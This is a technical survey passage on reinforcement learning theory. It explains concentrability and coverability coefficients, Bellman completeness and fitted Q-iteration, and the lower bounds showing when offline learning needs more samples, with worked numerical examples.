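# Coverability and coverage conditions in reinforcement learning theory: what they make learnable and what they do not

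## Occupancy measures, function classes and the two coverage coefficients

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner makes a sequence of decisions in an unknown environment, observes the outcomes and rewards, and tries to find a way of acting that earns more reward. Reinforcement learning theory studies how much experience this takes. The answer depends on where the experience comes from, since even a thousand hours of motorway driving, for example, provide little information about parking.

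Coverage conditions bound the ratio between how often a policy would visit a situation and how often that situation appears in the available data. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, trace the classical version to a 2003 paper by Munos, and for most of its history it was used in the theory of learning from logged data. Then Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked what follows if data with good coverage could exist, even if no one has them. They named the resulting quantity coverability, which is a property of the environment and does not depend on any particular dataset.

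### The episodic model

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). An episode lasts for a horizon of H steps. At step h the learner is in a state x_h, picks one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to a random next state, whose distribution P_h(x,a) depends only on the current state and action. The learner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards. Xie and colleagues fix the initial state x_1 and scale the rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. Both conventions hold from here on unless a result needs another.

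A policy π gives a probability for each action at every step and state. Its value J(π) is the expected total reward of an episode. The Q-function Q_h^π(x,a) is the expected total reward from step h onwards for a learner that is in state x, takes action a, and follows π afterwards. The optimal policy π* has the Q-function Q*. A learner that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q* in each state, which is called the greedy policy with respect to Q*.

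To compute Q* in a known environment one works backwards from the last step with the Bellman backup, an operator that turns a function of the next step's states and actions into a function of the current step's:

(𝒯_h f)(x,a) = R_h(x,a) + E[ max over a′ of f(x′,a′) ], with x′ drawn from P_h(x,a).

The right-hand side is the immediate reward plus the average value that f assigns to the best next action. If the function after the last step is set to zero, then Q*_h = 𝒯_h Q*_{h+1} at every h. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, derive this from Bellman's principle of optimality, by which the later part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. The Bellman error of a candidate f is the difference f_h − 𝒯_h f_{h+1}, and only Q* has a Bellman error of zero everywhere.

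The occupancy measure d_h^π(x,a) is the probability that policy π is in state x and takes action a at step h. For a fixed step, these probabilities sum to 1. Given the rewards R_h, they determine the policy's value J(π), which is the sum of d_h^π(x,a)·R_h(x,a) over all steps and state-action pairs.

In the offline problem, the learner never acts. It receives a fixed set of transitions (x, a, r, x′), where the pair (x, a) at step h comes from a data distribution μ_h. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, motivate this problem with clinical trials and online education, where there are no good simulators of patients or students and bad experiments do harm. In the online problem, the learner plays T episodes, choosing a policy before each one and seeing the whole trajectory.

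The goals also differ. One is to find, with high probability, an ε-optimal policy π̂, meaning J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε. The other is to keep regret low, where regret is the sum of J(π*) − J(π^t) over all T episodes and so includes mistakes made while learning. Low regret also achieves the first goal, because a policy picked uniformly at random from the T played falls short of the optimum by regret/T on average.

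Collecting its own episodes helps a learner only if it chooses its actions with some care. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with the combination lock, a chain of states with two actions in each. The correct action leads to the next state, the other leads to a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. A learner that acts at random reaches the reward with probability 2^−H, or about once in a million episodes for H = 20.

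### Why sample sizes should follow log|F|

For a learner that treats every state separately, as a row in a table, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved a lower bound in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. In the worst case, any algorithm needs on the order of (H³|X|A/ε²)·log(1/δ) episodes to find an ε-optimal policy with probability 1 − δ, where |X| is the number of states. Their rewards go up to 1 per step, so ε is measured against returns of up to H. In their hard instance, the learner can wait in an initial state until a fixed step before the end of the episode, when it has to leave. It then walks down a tree to a leaf and acts there. All but one of the combinations of departure time, leaf and action lead to the rewarding state with probability 1/2, and the remaining one has a slightly higher probability. Testing one combination gives no information about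 the others, so the learner has to test on the order of H|X|A of them. The same family of MDPs forces regret of order √(H³|X|AT).

This is infeasible when states are images. There are 2^100, or around 10^30, black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels, so the learner will almost never see the same one twice. To generalise, it needs a function class F = F_1 × … × F_H, a set of candidates for Q* such as all the functions a given neural network can represent.

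Supervised learning shows how many samples such a class ought to require. For one fixed classifier and n random examples, Hoeffding's inequality, as Jiang and Xie recall, keeps the gap between the classifier's error rate on the examples and its true error rate below √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Allowing each of |F| candidates a failure probability of δ/|F| and adding these probabilities up extends the guarantee to all candidates at once, with a gap of √(log(2|F|/δ)/(2n)). By this bound, a gap of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 3,501 examples for a million candidates and 6,264 for a trillion. The bound does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For infinite classes, |F| is usually replaced by a covering number, which counts the functions needed to approximate all the others.

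The goal in reinforcement learning theory is a guarantee that is polynomial in log|F|, H, 1/ε and often A, and does not depend on |X|. Known guarantees also depend on a coefficient that measures how hard the environment is to explore or how well the data cover it.

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

The mildest assumption on F is realizability, which means that Q*_h belongs to F_h for every h. Similarly, a class of MDPs is realizable if it contains the true MDP, and a class of policies is realizable if it contains an optimal one. Computing Q* for each model turns a realizable model class into a realizable value class that is no larger, and taking greedy policies turns a realizable value class into a realizable policy class that is no larger. Model realizability is therefore the strongest of the three assumptions and policy realizability the weakest.

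Realizability is enough for supervised learning, but even its strongest form is not enough for reinforcement learning. Foster and Rakhlin present a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues showing that, for any number of states |X|, there is a set of |X| MDPs with two actions each such that a learner who knows the set still suffers regret of order √(min{|X|, 2^H}·T), or T if that is smaller, on one of them. The logarithm of the class size is only log|X|, so something other than the size of the class must account for the difficulty.

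Much of the theory therefore adds a second condition on F, Bellman completeness, which requires that 𝒯_h f belong to F_h for every step h and every f in F_{h+1}. Algorithms that estimate backups by regression within F, such as fitted Q-iteration, rely on completeness because it puts the target of every regression inside the class. Completeness also implies realizability. The backup of the zero function at the last step is Q*_H, so Q*_H lies in F_H. Its backup Q*_{H−1} then lies in F_{H−1}, and so on down to step 1.

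The converse fails in the following two-step environment. From the start state, action a leads to state L with probability 0.9 and to state R with probability 0.1, while action b leads to L with probability 0.2 and to R with probability 0.8. Both L and R offer two actions, "left" and "right". Going left in L gives reward 1, and all other rewards are 0. So Q*_2 is 1 at (L, left) and 0 elsewhere, and Q*_1 is 0.9 for a and 0.2 for b. Let F_1 = {Q*_1} and F_2 = {Q*_2}. This class is both realizable and complete.

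We now add to F_2 a function g that is 1 at (R, left) and 0 elsewhere, which is a wrong guess about where the reward is. Q* is still in the class, since adding functions cannot remove it. But completeness no longer holds, because the backup of g is 0.1 for a and 0.8 for b, and F_1 contains no such function. Adding that function to F_1 would restore completeness, but the learner would need to know 0.1 and 0.8 to do so, and those are the transition probabilities it is trying to learn.

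Even the repaired class is complete only for this environment. Suppose that b led to R with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.1 to a dead end that pays nothing and has value 0 under every function in the class. Q* would keep the same values, so realizability would hold, but the backup of g would be 0.7 at b, which puts it outside F_1. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* makes the general point that completeness is a joint property of the class and the MDP, although people speak of a complete function class.

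Chen and Jiang describe the contrast between realizability and completeness as one of monotonicity, since adding functions to a class never hurts realizability but may break completeness. This conflicts with the standard practice of using a bigger network when the fit is poor. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class may violate completeness by more than a subset of it does.

Completeness holds in some known settings. Linear functions satisfy it when the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Chen and Jiang proved that a class of functions that are constant on groups of states is complete if and only if any two states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. Given a realizable class of models, one can also build a complete value class by adding the backups under every model, which increases log|F| only modestly. Outside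 such cases, completeness is hard to check, and it is implausible for a large neural network.

### Concentrability and coverability

The other ingredient concerns the data. For a data distribution μ = (μ_1, …, μ_H) and a set of policies Π, the concentrability coefficient is

C_conc(μ) = the largest value of d_h^π(x,a) / μ_h(x,a) over all π in Π, all steps h and all pairs (x,a).

We take 0/0 to be 0 and a positive number divided by 0 to be infinity. A value of 10 means that no policy in Π visits any state-action pair more than ten times as often as it appears in the data. The definition takes this form so that error bounds on the data also give error bounds for policies. If the squared error of an estimate averages e under μ_h, it averages at most C_conc(μ)·e under the occupancy of any policy in Π.

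Coverability drops the reference to given data and asks for the best value that any distribution could achieve:

C_cov = the smallest value of C_conc(μ) over all choices of μ.

When coverability is low, a good μ exists, but the learner does not know which one it is and must explore deliberately to benefit from it. The coefficient depends on Π. Chen and Jiang's version of concentrability ranges over all policies, including ones that change from step to step, whereas Xie and colleagues consider only the policies that are greedy for some function in F. Enlarging Π never lowers the coefficient, and a Π with a single policy has C_cov = 1, since that policy's own occupancy can serve as μ.

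The definition of coverability has been stable. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates it as an inherent measure of how diverse an MDP's state-action distributions are, and *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses the 2022 definition unchanged.

A minimum over all distributions looks awkward to compute, but Xie and colleagues showed that it has a closed form. Call the highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches the pair (x,a) at step h its reachability. Then

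C_cov = the largest, over steps h, of the sum over all (x,a) of the reachability of (x,a) at step h.

To prove the identity, fix a step and let m(x,a) be the reachability of each pair and M the sum of m(x,a) over all pairs. If a distribution μ has a ratio of at most C at this step, then m(x,a) ≤ C·μ(x,a) for every pair. Summing over the pairs gives M ≤ C, because μ sums to 1, so no distribution has a ratio below M. The best data distribution weights each pair in proportion to its reachability, μ(x,a) = m(x,a)/M. It attains the ratio M because every policy satisfies d(x,a) ≤ m(x,a) = M·μ(x,a). Applying this argument at each step and taking the worst step gives the identity.

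In the environment with L and R, let Π be all policies. The start state has two state-action pairs, each reachable with certainty, so the sum at step 1 is 2. Playing action a gives the highest probability of reaching L, 0.9, and playing action b gives the highest probability of reaching R, 0.8. Each of these states has two actions, so the sum at step 2 is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.4, which is C_cov. The table compares this optimum with data spread uniformly over the pairs at each step and with the records of a logger who picks action a 90% of the time at step 1 and acts uniformly at random at step 2.

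| Pair | Reachability | Uniform data | Ratio | Logger's data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, a | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Start, b | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 10 |
| L, either action | 0.9 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.415 | 2.2 |
| R, either action | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 | 0.085 | 9.4 |

Uniform data have a coefficient of 3.6 at step 2, close to the optimum. The logger's coefficient is 10 because it rarely plays b at step 1. Its coefficient at step 2 is nearly as large, because b is the main way to reach R. A logger that never played b would have an infinite coefficient. One that played a with probability 8/17 and then acted uniformly would reach the optimum of 3.4 exactly.

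Uniform data do well here because the state space is tiny. Suppose a thousand images replace L, each equally likely whenever the learner would have been in L. The reachability of L is then divided among the images but has the same total, so C_cov stays at 3.4. Uniform data now put weight 1/2002 on each state-action pair, so the ratio at R rises to 0.8 × 2002, about 1,600. Chen and Jiang warn that even when data are uniform over all pairs, the concentrability coefficient can grow with the number of pairs.

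The combination lock separates the two coefficients just as sharply. After the first step the learner is either on the chain or in the dead end, each of which some policy reaches with certainty. With two actions in each state the sum is 4, so C_cov = 4 however long the chain is. But data from random play have a coefficient of 2^H, because a random player reaches the last link and takes the right action there with probability 2^-H.

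No reachability exceeds 1, so C_cov is at most |X|·A, the size of the table, in every MDP. The interesting environments are those where it is far smaller. The simplest are contextual bandits, which have a single decision per episode. A context x arrives with probability p(x), which the learner cannot influence, and the learner picks an action. For each action a, some policy always plays a in context x, so the reachability of (x,a) is p(x). Summing over actions gives A·p(x), and summing over contexts gives C_cov = A, however many contexts there are.

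## Fitted Q-iteration on data that cover every policy

Concentrability first appeared in theory that assumes the learner already has data covering every policy well. If the function class also satisfies Bellman completeness, an algorithm made of H ordinary regressions finds a near-optimal policy.

### From the largest error to average errors

Until the early 2000s, most analyses of approximate dynamic programming tracked the largest error over all states. This error does not grow during the backward pass, because a backup averages over next states and an average of errors never exceeds the largest one. But regression only makes the squared error small on average over the data, so it can leave large errors in states that the data rarely contain. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, therefore derived bounds in terms of weighted average errors. These bounds need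 a limit on how far a policy's distribution can depart from that of the data, because a policy may spend most of its time in states that the data rarely contain.

The first such limit applied to single transitions. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, credit it to the 2003 paper. The limit requires that some constant C satisfy P(y|x,a) ≤ C·μ(y) for every state x, action a and next state y. Noisier dynamics allow a smaller C, and in continuous state spaces the condition excludes systems that are even partly deterministic.

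Munos and Szepesvári also used a weaker condition. Their model has no fixed horizon, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Let c(m) be the largest ratio, over all states and all sequences of m policies, between the probability of a state after m steps and its probability under μ. Their coefficient is the average of c(1), c(2) and so on with weights (1−γ)²·m·γ^(m−1), which sum to 1. This average never exceeds C, because one step from any starting distribution gives each state at most C times its probability under μ. *Performance Bounds in L_p norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (2007) had already used a coefficient on discounted future states.

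Unlike the older coefficients, the occupancy ratio in C_conc takes the worst step instead of a weighted average, allows a separate μ_h for each step, and compares state-action pairs instead of states. Munos and Szepesvári could compare states alone because they assumed a simulator, which let them try every action in each sampled state. A logged dataset has only one action per visit, so it must cover actions too.

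The single-transition constant C can be far larger than C_conc. Suppose the first action of an episode leads to one of a million states uniformly at random, and each of these states leads to its own distinct successor whatever action is taken. If the data are uniform over states and actions at each step, C_conc = A, because every policy also visits the states uniformly. But C is at least a million, because each successor has probability 1 given its predecessor, while at least one successor has probability at most one millionth under μ.

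### H regressions, from the last step to the first

Fitted Q-iteration takes n transitions (x, a, r, x′) for each step h, with (x,a) drawn from μ_h, and works as follows.

1. Set f̂_{H+1} = 0.
2. For h = H, H−1, …, 1, give every transition the target y = r + max over a′ of f̂_{h+1}(x′,a′). Let f̂_h be the function in F_h with the smallest sum of (f(x,a) − y)² over the n transitions.
3. Return the policy π̂ that takes, in state x at step h, the action with the highest f̂_h(x,a).

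Chen and Jiang point out that deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with neural networks, approximate fitted Q-iteration when they run on logged data and update their regression targets slowly.

Fitting Q-functions has a statistical advantage over fitting functions of the state alone. Munos and Szepesvári fitted functions of the state, so their targets were the maximum, over actions, of average simulated returns. The maximum of several noisy averages overestimates the maximum of the true averages, and removing this bias takes many simulated next states per action. Their estimation error under squared loss shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They expected switching to Q-functions to remove the problem. In a Q-function's backup the maximum is inside the expectation, so a single next state gives an unbiased target.

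### Deriving the guarantee

The first part of the proof concerns one regression. Fix a function f′ for step h+1. Given (x,a), the average of the target is (𝒯_h f′)(x,a), so the target equals the backup plus noise. By completeness the backup is in F_h, so this is a standard regression problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every step,

E under μ_h of (f̂_h − 𝒯_h f̂_{h+1})² ≤ e², where e² is a constant times log(H|F|/δ)/n.

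The function f̂_{h+1} depends on the data, so Chen and Jiang prove the bound for all possible f′ at once, which replaces log|F| by 2·log|F|. They get a squared error of order 1/n by using Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account. Hoeffding's inequality alone would give 1/√n. Bernstein's inequality is applied to the difference between the squared losses of a candidate g and of the true backup. The mean of this difference is the average squared distance between the two functions, and its variance is at most a constant times that mean, so the difference has little noise when g is close to the backup.

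The second part uses the error bound on the data to bound the error under any policy in Π. By the definition of concentrability, the squared error averages at most C_conc·e² under the policy's occupancy. The average absolute error is at most the square root of this, √C_conc·e.

The errors of the H steps then add up. Write b_h = f̂_h − 𝒯_h f̂_{h+1}, and let v be the largest value of f̂_1 at the initial state, which is the algorithm's own estimate of what it can earn. Along an episode of π̂, f̂_h equals the reward, plus the average of the largest f̂_{h+1} at the next state, plus b_h. Since π̂ takes the action with that largest value, one can substitute the same expression again at the next step, and so on to the end:

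v − J(π̂) = sum over h of E[b_h] under d_h^π̂.

The optimal policy need not take the action that f̂ ranks highest, so for π* each substitution gives only an inequality:

J(π*) − v ≤ − sum over h of E[b_h] under d_h^π*.

Adding the two lines cancels v. Each of the 2H remaining terms is at most √C_conc·e in size, so J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2H·√C_conc·e. Setting the right-hand side to ε and solving for n gives a sample size, per step, of order

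n = H²·C_conc·log(H|F|/δ)/ε².

The logger who rarely played b has C_conc = 10, so an average error can be √10 ≈ 3.2 times as large under a policy as on the data. With H = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million functions, the formula gives about 1.9 million transitions per step, ten times the 190,000 it gives for perfect coverage (C_conc = 1). A trillion functions would raise the 1.9 million only to 3.3 million. These figures leave out constants, which in Chen and Jiang's proof would multiply them by more than a hundred, so the formula is useful mainly for showing how the number of samples scales.

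Chen and Jiang's theorem for the discounted model gives a sample size of order C·ln(|F|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), with ε measured as a fraction of the largest possible return. Since 1/(1−γ) corresponds to the horizon, this sample size grows with the fourth power of the horizon, rather than the square as in the derivation above. Their proof first bounds the distance between f̂ and Q* and then converts that into a bound on the policy's loss, and each step introduces a factor of 1/(1−γ). Summing Bellman errors directly, as Jiang and Xie do, introduces only one.

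The final inequality involves the occupancies of only two policies, π* and π̂. Any learner needs data relevant to π*. But π̂ depends on the random data, so nobody can check in advance that μ covers it. The theorem therefore assumes that μ covers every policy the algorithm might return.

The proof also works with finer measures than the largest ratio. Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) showed that the loss depends on the expected square of a density ratio instead of its maximum. Jiang and Xie go further and compare only the Bellman errors that functions in F can have. For linear functions under completeness, it is then enough that the data cover the feature directions a policy visits, even if some states it visits never appear in the data.

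### Why one next state is not enough

A more direct method would search for the f in F whose squared Bellman error on the data, summed over all steps, is smallest. The obvious estimate of that error, the average of (f_h(x,a) − r − max f_{h+1}(x′,a′))², is wrong even with infinite data. It converges to

E under μ_h of (f_h − 𝒯_h f_{h+1})² + E under μ_h of Var(y | x,a),

where y is the target computed from f_{h+1}. Ordinary regression has a noise term as well, but there it is the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking. Here it depends on f_{h+1}, and the method favours functions whose values vary little across next states.

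The two-step environment with states L and R shows the damage. Recall that action a leads to L with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.2, and that only (L, left) pays a reward, of 1. Consider a rival to Q* with values 0.5 for a and 0.6 for b at the first step, 0.6 for (L, left), 0.4 for (R, left) and 0 for going right. On data uniform over the pairs at each step, the sums over both steps are:

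| Candidate | Squared Bellman error | Variance term | Naive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Rival | 0.096 | 0.005 | 0.101 |

The naive method picks the rival, whose greedy policy plays b and earns 0.2 on average instead of 0.9.

Jiang and Xie trace this double-sampling problem to Baird, who in 1995 proposed drawing two independent next states from the same pair (x,a). The product of the two resulting differences is an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. Drawing two next states from the same pair requires a simulator, since logged images hardly ever repeat.

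Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2007), in *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, used a correction that works on logged data from a single trajectory. One fits a second function g to the same targets and subtracts its loss from that of f_h. The variance appears in both losses and cancels. With g ranging over F_h, what remains in the limit is

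The excess squared error of f_h under μ_h is E_{μ_h}[(f_h − 𝒯_h f_{h+1})²] − min_{g ∈ F_h} E_{μ_h}[(g − 𝒯_h f_{h+1})²].

Completeness is what makes the subtracted term zero, since g can then equal the backup. Without it, the estimate is too low for those candidates whose backups the class fits badly. If F_1 contains only Q*_1 and the rival's first-step function, for instance, the corrected estimate of the rival's error at step 1 is 0, when the truth is 0.016. (Its error at step 2 still gives it away.)

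Fitted Q-iteration avoids the variance problem by fixing f̂_{h+1} before fitting f̂_h, so the regression targets have the same noise for every candidate at step h. Its proof needs completeness at a different point. The regression guarantee relies on f̂_h fitting the data at least as well as the backup 𝒯_h f̂_{h+1}, which is guaranteed only if the backup is one of the candidates.

When the function class is not closed under the Bellman backup, errors can grow at every step. Take two states that both lead to the second one with zero expected reward, and a class that assigns the value θ to the first state and 2θ to the second. The true values are 0, so the class is realizable with θ = 0. For any other estimate θ, both states have the target 2θ, which the class cannot represent, and least squares with equal weights returns 6θ/5. Over 20 steps, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.38. Jiang and Xie recall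 a result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that, without a fixed horizon, such a one-parameter class can make the iteration diverge even with unlimited data. Munos and Szepesvári's bound covers these cases through the inherent Bellman error, the largest distance between the backup of a function in the class and the class itself. The limiting loss in their theorem is proportional to this error, which is infinite in the divergent examples.

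### What happens without concentrability

*Tutorial notes on Sampling Based Fitted Dynamic Programming* remarks that dynamics violating the early concentration conditions would probably make it impossible to estimate performance from samples. Chen and Jiang proved a related theorem. They let the learner choose the data distribution, because it would be easy to make a learner fail by leaving the important states out of its data.

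The environments are complete trees of depth H in which each of the A actions leads to a different child. Every leaf gives reward 1 with probability 1/2, except one, which does so with probability 1/2 + ε. There is one environment for each choice of this leaf, so there are A^H in total, all with the same known, deterministic transitions. The learner receives the class F of their optimal value functions and a second class G that contains the backup of every function in F under every environment. Realizability and completeness therefore hold, with ln|F| = H·ln A and ln|G| at most twice that.

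Finding the good leaf amounts to finding the best of A^H slot machines, which takes on the order of A^H·ln(1/δ)/ε² plays even for a learner that explores freely. Because the transitions are known and deterministic, an exploring learner can reproduce any data distribution and run any offline algorithm on the result, so this lower bound also applies to offline learning. With two actions and H = 20, there are about a million leaves, while ln|F| is only 14. No data distribution can give every leaf more than a millionth of its weight, so C_conc is at least a million, and the lower bound is consistent with the upper bound for fitted Q-iteration.

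The theorem rules out polynomial guarantees that place no restriction on the dynamics, though a particular environment with a large coefficient could still be easy. Chen and Jiang concluded that concentrability is an assumption about the environment at least as much as about the data. They also showed that a good data distribution always exists when an environment's rich observations come from a finite set Z of hidden states and are themselves Markovian. In such environments, a mixture of at most |Z| policies' state distributions, combined with uniformly random actions, has a coefficient of at most |Z|·A.

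They could not prove a matching lower bound for completeness. They conjectured that realizability and concentrability together are not enough for a polynomial sample size, and they showed why the usual proofs would fail. A standard lower bound uses a family of environments whose size is exponential in the relevant parameters. But a learner that knows the family can build the classes F and G from it, as in the tree construction, and then succeed with a sample size that depends on the logarithm of the family's size.

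Hiding the states, so that the learner sees only the values that functions in F assign to them, also fails to block this if the environment has few states and the data cover them all. States with identical values under every function in F also have identical optimal values, because Q* is in F, so the learner can safely merge them and solve the smaller problem. A hard example would need a huge state space and a family so large that even the logarithm of its size is large. The conjecture stayed open until later work proved it by finding such an example.

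## Full data coverage with a class that is only realizable

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved Chen and Jiang's conjecture. They showed that without completeness, a learner can need a number of samples that grows with the number of states, even when C_conc is a small constant and the function class has only two members.

### A hidden subset of states

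The paper uses discounted environments but notes that a three-step version, which is easier to follow, is just as hard. In the start state, action 1 leads to a state W that gives reward 3/8. There are N intermediate states, and a hidden subset of them is called planted. Action 2 leads to a planted state chosen uniformly at random. A planted state leads to X with probability α and otherwise to Y. An unplanted state leads to Z with probability β and otherwise to Y. The rewards are 1 in X, 0 in Y and α/β in Z. Only the first action has any effect.

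There are two kinds of environment, and each kind contains one environment for every possible planted subset of the right size.

| | Planted share | α | β | Reward at Z | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Kind 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The learner must take action 1 in the first kind and action 2 in the second, and a mistake costs 1/8.

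A planted state has value α, and so does an unplanted state, because β·(α/β) = α. The value function therefore depends on the kind but not on the subset. Since later actions have no effect, all policies have the same Q-function. A class F with two functions, one per kind, thus contains Q^π for every policy in every environment, which is a much stronger condition than realizability of Q*.

The data distribution puts weight 1/8 on the start state, 1/2 on the intermediate states and 3/8 on W, X and Y, spread evenly over states and actions within each part. Z gets no weight, which concentrability allows because no policy reaches Z. The start state, W, X and Y each have weight 1/16 per action, so their ratios are at most 16. A policy visits a planted state with probability at most 4/N, and each action there has data weight 1/(4N), so the ratio is again at most 16. Hence C_conc ≤ 16 for any N.

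These data give the learner almost no information about which kind it faces. A transition from a random intermediate state leads to X with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 in the first kind and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 in the second. In both, it leads to Z with probability 3/8 and to Y with probability 1/2. The rewards at W, X and Y are also the same, and the data never include the reward at Z, which would distinguish the two kinds. Transitions out of the start state include some planted states, but this helps only if the same state is also the origin of another transition. Two transitions from the same intermediate state would also help, since both lead to X with probability 1/32 in the first kind and 1/16 in the second. Such repeats are rare when N is large.

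Foster and colleagues make this precise by averaging the distribution of the whole dataset over all subsets, separately for each kind. With at most N^(1/3)/20 samples, the two averages differ by at most 1/2 in total variation distance, the largest difference in probability they give any event. In the three-step version, every learner then loses at least 1/32 in some environment. If the intermediate states are black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, this lower bound holds for datasets of up to about 500 million samples.

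The family avoids the obstacle that stopped Chen and Jiang because the number of possible subsets is exponential in N, so its logarithm is of order N. A learner that built a complete class would have to include a function for each subset. For example, the backup of the first kind's value function in an environment of the second kind is 1/2 on planted states and 1/6 on unplanted ones. Fitted Q-iteration's sample size grows with log|F|, so it would be of order N.

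The construction requires random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the variance that causes the double-sampling problem disappears, and minimising the Bellman error succeeds under realizability and concentrability alone.

### Data on states that no policy reaches

The learner would do better with a smaller dataset that contained only planted intermediate states. The fraction of transitions to X would then estimate α, and 96 transitions would be enough to tell 1/4 from 1/2 with 95% confidence. An online learner could get the same information by playing action 2 in 96 episodes. Foster and colleagues use the term over-coverage for data on states that no policy reaches. A bound on C_conc does not exclude over-coverage, because the bound limits how far a policy's occupancy can exceed the data distribution but not how far the data distribution can exceed the occupancy.

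Real logs contain only states that some policy reached, so Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem in which the data are a mixture of distributions that policies can generate. They replace Z with another layer of planted and unplanted states, and repeat this L times. Unplanted states lead to the planted states of the next layer, and only the last layer leads to Z, which any policy reaches with probability of order 2^−L. The data can then include Z so rarely that a learner almost never sees its reward. For a coverage bound C, learning takes on the order of the smallest of |X|^(1/3)/(log|X|)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)) samples.

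Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that these data come only from the first two steps of an episode. A discounted model allows this because a single data distribution is used for all steps. With a fixed horizon, the data need to cover each step separately, and a real logging policy would also produce data from the later steps.

### Coverage after merging states

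Jia and colleagues study policy evaluation, the task of estimating the value of a given policy π_e, assuming that the class F contains the policy's Q-function. When the state space is huge, no state appears twice in the data, so the learner can distinguish states only by the values that functions in F assign to them. They prove that in the worst case the learner can do no better than to merge states with identical values.

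Merging states creates a new process on the groups. The probability of moving from one group to another is the average probability of moving there from the states in the first group, weighted by how often each state appears in the data with π_e's action. Running π_e in this process gives an aggregated occupancy. The aggregated concentrability coefficient C̄ is the largest ratio of the aggregated occupancy of a set of groups to that set's weight in the data with π_e's actions. Sets with aggregated occupancy below ε are excluded because they barely affect the estimate.

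Jia and colleagues prove that evaluation needs at least on the order of C̄/ε samples in the worst case, up to logarithms, and that C̄·H⁶·log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples are enough. Both bounds are linear in C̄, but their exponents of ε differ. C̄ can be smaller than the ordinary coefficient, and it equals 1 if all states fall into one group. In Foster and colleagues' three-step example, C̄ is infinite for the policy that takes action 2, because the merged intermediate states lead to Z with probability 3/8 and the data do not cover Z.

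The coefficient can also be very large when the data come from a single policy. Jia and colleagues' example has three states at each step. An episode starts in state 1 with probability (H−1)/(2H), in state 2 with probability 1/(2H), and otherwise in state 3. The policy π_e always takes action a, which moves the learner from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, and keeps it in state 3 after that. The other action, b, leaves the learner in state 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves it to state 3. The logging policy takes a with probability 1/H² and b otherwise. The ordinary coefficient is of order H³, with a factor of H² because the logging policy takes a so rarely.

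Now suppose that F assigns equal values to states 1 and 2. The logger is in state 1 at least (H−1)/3 times as often as in state 2, so most of the merged group's transitions under action a start in state 1 and end in the group. In the merged process, π_e therefore stays in the group with probability at least (H−1)/(H+2) at each step, although in the real environment it has left for good by step 3. For H = 20, π_e is still in the group at the last step of the merged process with probability above 2%, while the logger is there about once in a million episodes. C̄ grows exponentially with H.

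Whole trajectories contain more information, because the learner can see where two successive actions lead from a given state. In the hard instances built from this example, the learner can find the answer from this information. Jia and colleagues remove it by repeating each step of the environment K times. In the copies, action a leaves the state unchanged and action b draws a new state from the logger's distribution for that step. The logger picks either action with probability 1/2 in all but the last copy, so the probability that it never draws a new state is 2^−(K−1), about one in 500,000 for K = 20. The successive transitions in a trajectory are then nearly independent, as they were in the original dataset. The policy π_e always takes action a, so its value does not change, and the concentrability coefficient at most doubles. Evaluation from trajectories therefore also takes exponentially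 many samples in H.

This impossibility result concerns evaluation, and Jia and colleagues left open whether it extends to finding a good policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved a lower bound for policy learning that holds for trajectory data. Their data need to cover only the optimal policy, so the bound does not settle the case of full coverage.

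*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) introduces a coverage parameter for linear function classes. When the features only indicate which group a state belongs to, the parameter reduces to a version of aggregated concentrability.

### Pushforward coverage and a tournament between value functions

One way out is to demand more of the data. Pushforward coverage requires constants C_S and C_A such that, for all states and actions,

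P_h(x′ | x,a) ≤ C_S·μ_{h+1}(x′) and μ_h(a | x) ≥ 1/C_A,

and that the initial distribution is also at most C_S times the data distribution. Let C = C_S·C_A. This is the single-transition limit from Munos's early work, with a condition on actions added. It applies to every state, including those that no policy reaches. In Foster and colleagues' example it fails, because unplanted states lead to Z with probability 1/2 or more and the data do not contain Z. Data that did contain Z would end the difficulty, since a single sample there shows whether the reward is 1/3 or 1.

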